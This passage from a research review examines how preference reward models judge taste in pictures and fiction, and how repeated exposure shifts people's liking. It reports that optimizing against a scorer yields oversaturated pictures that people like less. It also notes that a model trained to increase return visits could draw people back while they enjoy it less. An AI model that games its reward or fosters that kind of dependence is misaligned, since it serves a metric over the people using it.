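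The researchers then gave reward models both pictures and the rewritten prompt. The models included CLIP and BLIP, which measure how well a picture matches a text and have had no preference training.

| Model | Chose the better-fitting picture | AUROC (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.385 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | 0.534 |
| MPS | 70.6% | 0.580 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.709 |
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.713 |
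| CLIP | 91.3% | 0.810 |
| BLIP | 96.5% | 0.888 |

Other figures in the paper imply that the deliberately ugly picture was the right answer in most pairs, so a scorer that always chose the uglier picture would have achieved a high percentage. The models rank in the same order on AUROC, a measure of ranking accuracy that allows for this imbalance.

HPSv3 did worse than guessing because it usually gave a higher score to the conventional picture that ignored the request. CLIP and BLIP handled the same prompts well, so the prompts weren't too hard to understand. One reason may be that HPSv3's annotators had instructions to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics together, and not to consider only how well the picture matched the text. The training prompts probably also included few requests for ugly pictures.

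In a second test, the researchers generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, keeping everything else as similar as possible. When the prompt described an angry face, HPSv3 chose the angry version over the happy one only 19% of the time. It chose correctly 32% of the time for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP chose correctly 96% of the time for anger, 79% for fear and 95% for sadness.

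#### Whether the generators complied

One useful measure of the generators is how far a picture's HPSv3 score fell when the prompt asked for ugliness. The researchers scored the pictures made with and without that request against the original caption, so a large fall means that the request made the picture much less conventionally beautiful.

| Generator | Focus of its extra training | Fall in score |
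|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Standard version | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | Conventional beauty and matching the prompt | 1.1 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 2.8 |
| Flux Krea | One team's taste | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Standard version | 5.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, tuned | High PickScore ratings | 2.8 |
| Nano Banana | Google's closed model | 9.4 |

DanceFlux, which its developers trained partly on HPSv2.1 scores, barely changed its pictures when asked for ugly ones. Its attempt fitted the request better than its ordinary picture only about 36% of the time. The tuned version of Stable Diffusion also made prettier pictures than the standard version, but it wasn't significantly less likely to change them in the requested direction. So training toward conventional beauty can weaken a model's response to such prompts without making it ignore them.

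Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 real photographs with deliberate effects such as blur, grain or extreme exposure. They generated a clean picture of the same content for each one. Even when the prompt specified the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

Their evidence from famous art is less convincing. They report that Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scores 5.23 on HPSv3, while attractive AI pictures often score between 10 and 15. But Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful only relative to one another, and training compares pictures made from the same prompt, so scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale. The photograph test avoids this problem because both pictures have the same prompt.

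#### The case for a conventional default

Most people who ask for a picture probably want an attractive one, so a conventional default is reasonable. Guo and colleagues accept such a default when the user hasn't said otherwise. The dispute is about explicit requests. When someone asks for a bleak, blurred photograph, the majority's taste is very weak evidence of what that person wants.

A developer might still accept the loss if few users make such requests and fulfilling them makes everyone else's pictures worse. Nano Banana makes attractive pictures by default and ugly ones on request, which suggests that this trade-off is avoidable.

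Guo and colleagues go further and argue that generators pull their users toward the majority's taste, an effect they call "reversed alignment." That may happen, but their experiments tested models and didn't measure anyone's taste before and after they used a generator.

### Attractive faces and the taste behind a score

Mannering and colleagues studied one kind of conventional beauty, facial attractiveness, in more detail. They had 47 people rank sets of four faces, telling them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. Everyone then rated how attractive each face was.

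Among the real photographs, people tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when the instructions asked about image quality. The tendency was stronger when the instructions asked about aesthetic preference. This is fairly good evidence that looks affect judgments of quality, but the photographs of attractive people may also have been better, which would produce the same pattern.

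The researchers used the rankings to simulate how this could affect a leaderboard. AI faces that people found attractive finished about 124 Elo points ahead of less attractive real faces, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points. The two leads can't be compared directly, though, because the gap in attractiveness was 34 points on a 100-point scale in the first simulation and 10 in the second.

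Reward models showed the same tendency. The researchers edited 100 faces along 40 attributes, such as age, hair color and attractiveness, and checked which edits went with higher scores. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores of four of the five models, at between 0.49 and 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, at 0.30. Its annotators had instructions to judge fidelity, harmlessness and how well the picture matched the text, and those instructions may have reduced the tendency.

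Using these scores to improve pictures made the faces in them more attractive. Given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face," the generator PixArt-α produced faces with a predicted attractiveness of 0.15 out of 1. After 20 steps of adjusting the generator's starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score, their predicted attractiveness was 0.87. In a separate experiment, training two generators on preference scores made their faces more attractive, noticeably younger and more often female.

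Not all of this is clearly bias. Someone asked to rank faces by aesthetic preference follows the instructions by favoring attractive ones. The Vienna raters also agreed much more about faces than about abstract art, so attractiveness is the kind of shared taste that a consensus score should pick up. Favoring attractive faces becomes an error when a developer uses the score to measure image quality, or when the preference overrides the prompt.

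Mannering and colleagues show that a developer can largely remove the effect by adjusting each score for the face's predicted attractiveness. This cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 scores from 0.33 to 0.09 for one generator's pictures. But the correction works only for a bias someone has already noticed and measured.

Other scorers have different biases. *The Algorithmic Gaze* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audited the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates a picture without using its prompt. According to Mannering and colleagues' summary of the audit, the predictor systematically scores images of women higher than images of men and LGBTQ+ people. Ma and colleagues noticed that an open-source aesthetic scorer strongly favored oil paintings, and trained their own scorer to select photographs.

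According to Guo and colleagues, the team behind Flux Krea argues that averaging people's preferences leads to compromises that make nobody happy. The team trained its image generator toward its own taste instead, partly to avoid the typical AI look. Flux Krea responded better to requests for ugliness than the other Flux models, but training on a narrower taste may not be the reason, because Flux Krea also started from a version of Flux with less previous training. A generator trained on one team's taste will also suit people who share that taste better than people who don't.

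### Predicting one person's taste in pictures

A personalized reward model can learn each person's taste, so developers don't have to choose between the average taste and one team's. For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 AI-generated pictures from about 200 people, with about 15 ratings per picture. Their model, PAMELA, combines the picture and prompt with a person's demographic details and a set of learned numbers that represent that person's taste. For a new user, it uses 15 example ratings to find the five most similar people in the training data, then blends their numbers to represent the new user's taste.

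The hardest test used pairs of pictures that different people had ranked in opposite orders. PAMELA predicted choices correctly 61.4% of the time for people in its training data and 55.2% of the time for new people, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results show some ability to predict personal taste, but not much for new users. Even 50% may be too low a benchmark, because if ten people preferred one picture and two preferred the other, a single consensus score could be right for ten of the twelve. The fairest comparison would be with a consensus model on the same pairs.

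Across all pairs, PAMELA predicted new users' choices 66.3% of the time and HPSv3 64.3%. Some of that two-point gain may come from training on pictures by newer generators rather than from personalization. Many pairs were close to ties. When Maerten and colleagues excluded pairs that a person had rated almost equally, PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80%, although HPSv3's also improved.

#### Making pictures for a particular person

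Maerten and colleagues then used the scores to make new pictures. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, a generator drew them all, and the reward model chose the best one as the starting point for the next round. This is best-of-N repeated up to five times. In a blind comparison with 18 prompts, people chose between pictures that different reward models had guided:

| Pictures | Elo rating | Expected wins against the original |
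|---|---|---|
| PAMELA, for the person judging | 1065 | 57% |
| PAMELA, for somebody else | 1038 | 53% |
| Original picture, no optimization | 1016 | – |
| HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

PAMELA kept nearly half of its gain when it optimized the pictures for someone else, so part of the benefit came from a better general reward model and the rest from personalization. The study personalized pictures for only six people, all from the training data, so the result would probably be weaker for a new user.

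HPSv3 was the second-best predictor of individual choices, yet optimizing pictures against its score made people like them less. Maerten and colleagues describe those pictures as oversaturated and generic. The caption researchers saw the same problem when their model's reward rose but its win rate fell.

A follow-up model, *HPSv3++*, is meant to address this by adjusting for how capable the generator is and how far its reinforcement learning has gone. It does not adjust for who is looking at the picture.

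#### Interviewing people about their taste

Another approach is to ask people what they like. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) had 30 people each rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5. A chatbot then interviewed them about subjects, stories and experiences that appealed to them. A language model used the interviews to describe features that might matter to each person and scored every photograph on those features. These scores were combined with a standard image model that had learned from the person's ratings.

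On 45 new photographs, the system's average error was 0.549 points, only 2.3% lower than the standard image model's 0.561. On the 59 photographs that people had given the top rating, the error fell by an average of 21%. Those photographs matter most for a product that tries to find pictures someone will love.

Other people made the worst predictions. Each participant studied five others' earlier ratings and interview summaries, then predicted those people's remaining ratings. The mistakes tended toward the predictor's own taste. This suggests that a labeler can't reliably stand in for a user with different taste, even after reading about that user.

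The system's error was also smaller than the difference between ratings the same person gave more than two weeks apart. Abe and colleagues suggest that AI may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self. But the comparison favors the AI. If each rating is a stable opinion plus random error, the difference between two ratings includes both errors, so it would typically be about 1.4 times as large as the error of a model that predicted the stable opinion perfectly. A model could therefore have a smaller error than the difference between a person's ratings without predicting that person's taste especially well.

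The two personalization studies are hard to compare. Abe and colleagues measured errors in predicted ratings, which a model can reduce just by learning that someone gives high scores. PAMELA's test on conflicting pairs is closer to what a developer needs because it depends on which picture a person prefers. PAMELA also used 15 ratings for a new user, while Abe and colleagues' interview system used 255 per person. Their 30 participants were all in their twenties, and 25 were men.

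### Three benchmarks for fiction and other writing

Judging a story takes much longer than judging a picture, so researchers have looked for faster ways to label fiction. Three recent benchmarks use quite different methods.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench from 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The texts include stories, poems, scripts, speeches and advertisements. The researchers first removed responses with serious errors. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative enough to publish and 1 meant formulaic.

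Standard reward models averaged 52.7%, barely better than guessing. The paper contrasts this with 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing, but only one of the three reasoning models did that well, and only in English:

| Reward model | Writes out reasoning | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
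| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

In English, RM-Mistral did as well without reasoning as the larger DeepSeek-based model did with it. Two of the standard models, AceMath and Skywork-Gemma, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. AceMath is a reward model for mathematics, so its poor performance on poetry isn't very surprising.

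Ying and colleagues stress how much each model's accuracy varies between genres, but some genres seem to have very few pairs. Two models scored 18.2% and 81.8% on Chinese poetry, which is what two and nine correct answers out of eleven would give.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of stories that people posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts, and counted the story with more upvotes as the winner. To reduce the effect of luck and timing, it included a pair only if each story had at least 10 upvotes, the gap in upvotes was clear, and the winner was posted later than the loser. It also balanced the data so that longer stories didn't win more often.

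This cleaning mattered more than the amount of data. A small model trained on 43,827 cleaned pairs did better than the 65% to 70% reached by versions trained on hundreds of thousands of less carefully filtered pairs. On 2,480 newer pairs, the best reward models reached 78% and the best general chatbot tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%.

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, made the task harder by having reward models pick the best of four stories, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best existing model, GPT-4o, chose correctly 66.3% of the time, and their own model, StoryReward, did so 75.0% of the time. They found that existing reward models did worse when the preferred story was by a person and the others were by AI. Using such reward models to train a writing model could push it away from human fiction.

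### Why reasoning helped in one study and hurt in another

In *LitBench*, reasoning lowered accuracy. A reward model trained to answer only "A" or "B" reached 78%, while one trained on GPT-4.1's explanations to write an explanation before answering reached 72%.

*LitBench* better isolates the effect of reasoning, because Fein and colleagues trained the same base models on the same pairs with and without explanations. The models compared in *Beyond Correctness* also differ in base model and earlier training, so something other than reasoning may explain the 81.8%. Two of its reasoning models are about the same size, yet their English scores differ by 25 points. Ying and colleagues also tested 14 general language models as judges and found almost no relationship between reasoning ability and accuracy. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't use explicit reasoning,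 scored 68.7%.

The source of the explanations probably matters too. GPT-4.1, which wrote them, agreed with Reddit's votes only about 70% of the time when it judged stories itself. A model that learns to imitate its explanations may pick up reasons that sound good but have little to do with what readers liked. Fein and colleagues found that most features of the explanations had little connection with whether the verdict was right, although verdicts were right more often when the explanation discussed the plot. Larger models lost less accuracy when they explained their verdicts, with the score rising to 74%.

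The labels may also be part of the answer. Ying and colleagues' annotators followed a written guide that defined creative and formulaic writing, and a model can work through criteria like these step by step. Reddit users vote for whatever they enjoy, which often seems to be a twist or a clever punchline. Reasoning may therefore help more with applying the guide than with predicting Reddit votes. To test this, researchers could run the same model with and without reasoning on both sets of labels.

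### What the fiction labels measure

None of the three benchmarks shows how much readers disagree about a pair of stories. *Beyond Correctness* kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the gap in scores was large enough. The first condition is always met when all three annotators have a preference, because there are only two texts to choose from. The labels therefore reflect a majority of trained raters applying a particular guide, and that majority may be only two to one.

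*LitBench* measures popularity on one website, and upvote totals don't show whether the people who liked one story had also read the other. The researchers also had 46 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compare new AI-written stories. Each pair contained the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest out of 64. People chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time, a small advantage for stories at opposite ends of the ranking. However, stories by the same generator may not have differed much in quality.

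The *LitBench* model also scored close to chance on four of five outside writing benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly use edited AI text, so the test changes both the audience and the material. As with the humor models, accurately predicting one audience's votes doesn't show that a model can judge quality in general.

StoryReward relies more on AI judgments. For its benchmark, four language models ranked the stories, and people checked the result or decided themselves when the models strongly disagreed. Only about 6,000 of the roughly 100,000 training pairs were based on how many people had read each story. Another 30,000 paired a human-written story with a version that an AI had deliberately made worse. These pairs can teach a model to notice a ruined ending, but they don't show much about which of two good stories a particular reader would prefer.

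The best evidence for StoryReward comes from a separate test of best-of-N selection. A language model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked them. StoryReward's choice ranked above those of five other reward models in 68% to 75% of cases. Some of those models were weak, and one had scored below chance on the main benchmark. But because people did the final ranking, the result shows more than agreement among AI models.

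### Sameness in open-ended writing

A reward model that can't predict which of several good answers a reader would prefer may still push a writing model toward one of them. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar finished models' answers are, using 26,000 real requests that each have many possible good answers. It found that a single model often repeats itself, and that different companies' models also give strikingly similar answers.

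In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. Most of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups. The larger one compared time to a river, and the smaller one to a weaver.

This is strong evidence that the models give similar answers, but weaker evidence about why. Preference training could cause the similarity by magnifying the preferences of small majorities or by rewarding familiar text. But the models also learned from much of the same writing, and some may have trained on one another's outputs. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would have to compare each model before and after that stage. Whatever the cause, the similarity is a problem for users because switching to another company's chatbot may not get them a different kind of answer.

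The study also collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when people's preferences differed, even if the answers were of similar overall quality. A writing model could safely offer variety in these cases.

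## Experiments on how repeated exposure changes liking

Someone who asks a chatbot for a metaphor about time may enjoy reading that time is a river. By the fifth time they read it, they may be sick of the comparison or fond of it. In psychology, the mere exposure effect is the rise in liking for something after people have met it several times, and satiation is the fall in liking after they have met it too often. Preference pairs from people seeing both outputs for the first time can't show which outcome to expect.

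### Why liking can rise and then fall

Van Paasschen, Bacci and Melcher (2015), in *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings*, describe a two-factor account of how repeated exposure can either raise or lower liking. People start out wary of something new and like it more as they learn that it is harmless. But boredom also builds up, and after too many encounters it outweighs the gain. Learning may also be rewarding in itself. If so, people should tire of a one-line pun sooner than a poem, because they finish learning simple things sooner.

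Together the two factors produce an inverted U, which a simple curve can describe:

liking after n exposures = a + b × n − c × n²

Here, a is the initial liking, b is the early gain per exposure, and c measures how quickly the gain turns into a loss. Liking peaks after b/(2c) exposures and returns to its initial level after b/c.

Researchers pooled 268 exposure curves from 81 articles and found that liking typically rose with repeated exposure and then fell. This pattern held for pictures and other visual material but not for sounds. Because the result averages very different experiments, it doesn't show when a particular joke will go stale. As a rough guide, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) note in *Headlines win elections* that exposure effects are usually reliable after about ten presentations and can reverse for some materials after 30 or more.

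How often people see something may matter less than whether they see it more often than the things around it. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) argue in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* that repetition works mainly by making something stand out from its surroundings. They compared older experiments in which people saw certain Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated these characters 0.77 when the other characters appeared three times each, but −0.02 when the others appeared 243 times. Because those experiments had different participants, Mrkva and Van Boven ran their own, varying both the absolute and the relative number of exposures. Seeing something more often than the other items raised liking, while the absolute number of exposures had no significant effect. If this applies to writing, how much a reader likes ten jokes in one format could depend on whether they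 are half of what the chatbot writes or a tiny fraction of it.

### How the effect depends on the material and the first impression

*Listen, Learn, Like!* (Green, Bærentsen and colleagues, 2012) used short melodies composed for the experiment, so nobody could have heard them before. Over about an hour, 21 people heard some of the melodies twice, some eight times and some 32 times. They then rated these melodies and six new ones. They liked the melodies they had heard 32 times more than the new ones, but no other difference was significant, and the overall effect of exposure was only just significant. Liking had not begun to fall by the 32nd hearing, which fits the pooled result for sounds. It might still fall later, and results for 13-second melodies may not apply to a song that someone hears every day for a month.

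The effect of repeated exposure seems to depend on first impressions too. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues, 2015), 40 people smelled six odors and an odorless pen in each of six sessions, at least a day apart. Ratings increased for lilac and shampoo but did not change significantly for two unpleasant odors (cheese and feces) or the most pleasant one (strawberry). The researchers conclude that exposure has the most effect on things people feel neutral or mildly positive about.

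If captions worked the same way, repetition would help a mildly amusing one and do little for one that readers already loved or hated. But the largest rise, 111 points on a 600-point scale, was for the pen with no smell. That pen had no smell for people to come to like, so part of the rise may reflect people growing more comfortable with the task or using the scale differently. Everyone smelled everything equally often, so the experiment can't separate these explanations from exposure.

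Some studies find that repeated exposure has no effect on liking. The British Psychological Society has reported on one that used faces. The researchers thought people might be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone based only on a face, a reluctance they probably wouldn't feel about a song.

Most of these experiments use ratings, but preference pairs record choices. Pfister and colleagues tested choices by having people click through 40 pages of an invented newspaper to follow some share prices. Nearly every headline mentioned one politician, and a few mentioned another. People then voted for one of the two. The researchers' effect sizes imply that about 80% chose the more frequent name after neutral or mildly positive headlines, and about 63% after a balanced mix. After clearly negative headlines, neither name had a strong advantage. These results apply to taste only by analogy,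 because the voters knew almost nothing else about the candidates, whereas a reader choosing between two captions can read both.

### Why repeated judging tends to find fatigue

Some studies find that people like things more with repeated exposure, while others find that liking steadily declines. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the task explains much of the difference. In a typical mere exposure experiment, people see things repeatedly and rate them only at the end, whereas in studies of aesthetic fatigue, they judge the same things repeatedly.

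Judging takes effort, and someone deciding for the tenth time whether a photograph is beautiful may have little left to notice. Mere exposure experiments and repeated-judgment studies also make different comparisons. Suppose that repeated viewing adds 0.3 points of liking for a picture, while an hour in the laboratory makes people rate everything 0.5 points lower. A mere exposure experiment compares often-seen pictures with rarely seen ones at the end of the hour, when ratings of both are 0.5 points lower, so it finds a gain of 0.3. A repeated-judgment study compares late ratings with early ones, so it finds a loss of 0.2.

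Liu and colleagues had 40 people judge 40 photographs of buildings as "beautiful" or "not beautiful," then judge the same photographs again. The share judged beautiful didn't change, although brain responses to the ordinary photographs did. This is a weak test of fatigue, because one repetition may not be enough and a yes-or-no answer can miss small changes.

A professional labeler who judges hundreds of captions a day for AI training resembles a participant in a fatigue study, while most users read captions without rating them. A labeler's boredom with a joke format is therefore weak evidence that users are bored with it.

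### Exposure to good and bad paintings

If exposure made people like everything more, a company could make almost any style popular by repeating it. But exposure might also help people notice quality, in which case it could improve their judgment as well as shift their preferences.

Cutting (2003) concluded that exposure helps maintain the artistic canon, with famous paintings staying popular partly because people keep seeing them. Adults tended to prefer Impressionist paintings whose images were more common, whether or not they recognized them. Children's preferences did not follow how common the images were, which makes sense if the preference comes from years of exposure. After Cutting briefly showed students some of the lesser-known paintings, the students liked those paintings more.

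Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) objected that all the paintings in Cutting's study were good. They compared landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, with landscapes by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whom critics often dismiss as kitsch. One of the researchers reports in the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* that after exposure people liked Kinkade's paintings less and Millais's more. The 2013 paper's abstract includes only the finding that exposure to bad art makes people like it less.

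The result is interesting, but the evidence comes from only two painters, who differ in much more than quality. The way Meskin and colleagues chose the bad paintings is also a problem. They had first picked other supposedly bad works, but came to like them after living with them for a while. They dropped those works, reasoning that truly bad paintings should have become less likeable. Participants could still have reacted to Kinkade's paintings in any way, but researchers who exclude bad paintings that people come to like can't conclude that exposure never makes people like bad paintings more.

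This pattern may also appear without people learning anything about quality. Mrkva and Van Boven argue that exposure both raises liking and makes opinions more extreme. Both effects increase liking for things people already like, but they work against each other for things people dislike.

Directly teaching people about art doesn't seem to change their preferences much, at least in the short run. Van Paasschen and colleagues gave 20 novices a brief training session on abstract art and portraits before the novices rated works in a museum. Their preferences differed only slightly from those of 20 untrained novices.

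The Kinkade result suggests that people may prefer some generated pictures at first but like them less after repeated viewing. The oversaturated pictures produced by optimizing against HPSv3 are natural candidates. A developer could test this by asking people to compare the same two pictures on first viewing and again after several days of seeing both.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

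Most of these experiments repeat the same melody or painting, but chatbot users rarely see exactly the same output twice and instead encounter the same style of writing repeatedly. The best evidence on this kind of exposure comes from the trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers recruited 2,028 adults who matched the UK population in age, gender and race, and 1,996 of them took part in at least one conversation. Each person talked with one of five versions of the same language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions differed in the strength, from −1 to +1, of a steering vector, a set of numbers that the researchers added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. Adding the vector made the model relationship-seeking, so it joked, showed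 personality, expressed emotions and claimed experiences of its own. Subtracting the vector made it formal and distant. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK politics, and gave half of them a model that remembered earlier conversations.

After each conversation, people rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the model was, from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By session 20, the difference was 4 points. Helpfulness ratings differed by an average of only 0.2 points over the month, with no significant change over time.

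#### Working out the trend

Engagingness ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones. The gap therefore shrank by 0.36 points per session:

- Over the 19 steps from session 1 to session 20, it shrank by 19 × 0.36, or about 6.8 points, which accounts for the fall from 11 to 4.
- If the trend continued, the whole gap would close after 11 / 0.36, or about 31 sessions, which is roughly six weeks of weekdays.

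The second figure is an extrapolation, because the daily conversations ended after four weeks. People often get used to things quickly at first and then more slowly, so the warmer versions might have kept a small lead indefinitely.

Slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people liking the distant model more over time. Satiation with one manner and a mere exposure effect for the other would produce this pattern. General tiredness with rating would not, because it should have lowered the ratings of both models.

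Changing expectations could also explain why the gap in enjoyment ratings narrowed. Each person used only one version, and people may have rated each conversation against what they had come to expect. Ratings of both versions would then drift toward the middle even if people enjoyed them as much as before. Kirk and colleagues treat the steady helpfulness ratings as a sign that the change was specific to enjoyment, but those ratings barely differed between the two versions to begin with. Letting people try both versions side by side at the end of the month would be a more convincing test.

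The conversation topic had a similar effect. In the first session, people who discussed personal matters rated the model 2.6 points more engaging than people who discussed politics, but this lead shrank by about 0.22 points per session. At that rate, it disappeared after about 12 sessions, well within the trial. The version with a relationship-seeking strength of 0.5 was the most appealing, and people liked the most relationship-seeking version less.

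#### What this means for one-shot preference pairs

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate how much people will later like a relationship-seeking model. Optimization can make this error much larger. If 60 of 100 people prefer a warm reply to a formal one on first contact, and the gap between the replies' Bradley–Terry scores then shrinks by 62%, as the engagingness gap did, the split a month later would be about 54–46. This is only an illustration, because rating points don't convert directly into Bradley–Terry scores.

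Training would magnify this seemingly small change. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier sixty–forty caption example, it would turn the first split into a ratio of about 58 to one and the later split into only about five to one.

Collecting more votes based on first impressions wouldn't fix this, because those votes may already be an accurate record of what people like at first. A developer would need comparisons from people who have used the model for weeks. Some labelers could use one version every day for a month before comparing it with another, but that would be slow and expensive.

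The trial measured reactions to a conversational manner that includes humor, so it is closer to taste than the election experiments are. But nobody rated jokes, stories or pictures, so the result applies to them only by analogy. People might tire of prose faster or slower than they tire of friendliness.

### Liking something less and wanting it more

People can keep returning to something they enjoy less than they used to. Kirk and colleagues therefore distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the desire to seek or continue it.

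Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each week that their conversations were over. Sadness averaged 6 points higher for the relationship-seeking versions. It rose over the month for all versions, and faster for the more relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, so wanting may not have been building steadily.

People who had used relationship-seeking versions also reported an intention to seek AI companionship in future that was about 5.8 points higher. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the model's manner had no significant effect on this intention a month later.

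Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, but about a quarter would fall into this group even if people's trends in liking and wanting were random and unrelated. The comparison between versions of the AI is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern.

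The distinction between liking and wanting affects which data a developer should trust. A rating after a conversation mostly measures liking, while a count of return visits is closer to measuring wanting. A model trained to increase return visits could bring people back more often while they enjoyed it less.

#### Electronic music as an unfamiliar taste

Liking and wanting also seem to diverge in music. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) reports a 12-week study of 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who were not very familiar with electronic music. Participants listened to a three-minute mix every weekday during the middle four weeks and received no recommendations in the four weeks before or after. One group heard a different genre each day, from a set of 20, while the other heard only trance.

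The group that heard many genres opened the playlists of full tracks more often, with a median of 15 people per session compared with 9 in the trance group. They seemed to like the music slightly less, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Variety may have made people more curious without making them like the music more. A developer who judged the recommendations only by ratings would have missed the greater interest in the playlists.

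The researchers also asked participants how often they would be open to listening to an hour of electronic music, on a scale from "not even monthly" to "every day." Openness rose a little right after the four weeks of listening, but the increase was no longer statistically significant a month later. Porcaro and colleagues infer that the effect fades quickly once exposure stops. The data don't really establish that, because openness was still somewhat higher than at the start, and an effect can lose significance without disappearing.

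Both groups heard electronic music, so the study had no unexposed group for comparison. People were also quite open from the start, with a median score of 4 out of 5, which left little room for a rise. The study is about taste itself, but it is only weak evidence that a month of exposure changes it.

#### Choosing an AI for emotional support

Larger experiments outside art have found that using an AI changes people's later choices. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people first said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked with the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a person.

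Most of the difference between the AI and human groups seems to have come from people who talked with a stranger and became more willing to do it again. In Shi and colleagues' data, the share of this group who wanted an AI fell from about 62% before the conversation to 45.5% afterward. In the group who talked with an AI, the share started at about 68% and barely changed. Shi and colleagues instead present the result as evidence that using AI makes people more willing to choose it again.

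A longer study with OpenAI gives better evidence of a shift toward AI. For 28 days, 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after, people said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues:

| Conversation topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
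| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The share of the personal group who would choose a human also fell, from 82.6% to 72.3%. All three groups used the same chatbot every day, so the content of the conversations seems to matter more than simple exposure.

But the groups already differed at the start. If they were about the same size, random assignment would rarely produce a gap as large as 31.6% against 20.2%. The gap may have come from dropouts and exclusions among the 2,539 people who enrolled. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, which helps, but the groups may have differed in other ways too. The study also recorded what people said they would choose, not whom they turned to in daily life.

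These choices are closer to wanting than to liking, and part of the change may be learning. In the five-minute experiments, people who talked with the AI found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. Similarly, a reader who has avoided AI-written poems might choose one after reading a good example, without changing their mind about what makes a poem good.

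## Studies of how audiences respond to recognizable AI style

People can also turn against a style because they have learned to recognize it as machine-made. Unlike satiation, this doesn't require boredom. Someone who has heard that chatbots overuse the word "delve" may think less of an essay the first time they see one that uses it. If enough readers learn such signs, features that used to win blind comparisons could start to lose, while a reward model trained on the old comparisons would keep rewarding them.

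For readers to turn against recognizable AI style, they would have to suspect from the writing that a machine produced it, and that suspicion would have to make them like it less. Most experiments test one of these steps and measure each person only once, so they show a difference at one moment, not a change in taste. Yearly interviews with painters and counts of words in published papers show change over time, but neither measures what ordinary readers enjoy.

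### How experts and general readers judge AI prose

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI and human imitations of 50 celebrated authors. The human imitations were written by 28 writers from leading American MFA programs in creative writing. The writers and the AI models received the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts by the author being imitated, a description of the author's style and a summary of the passage to write. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

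The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which came from AI. The writers never judged their own excerpts. In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

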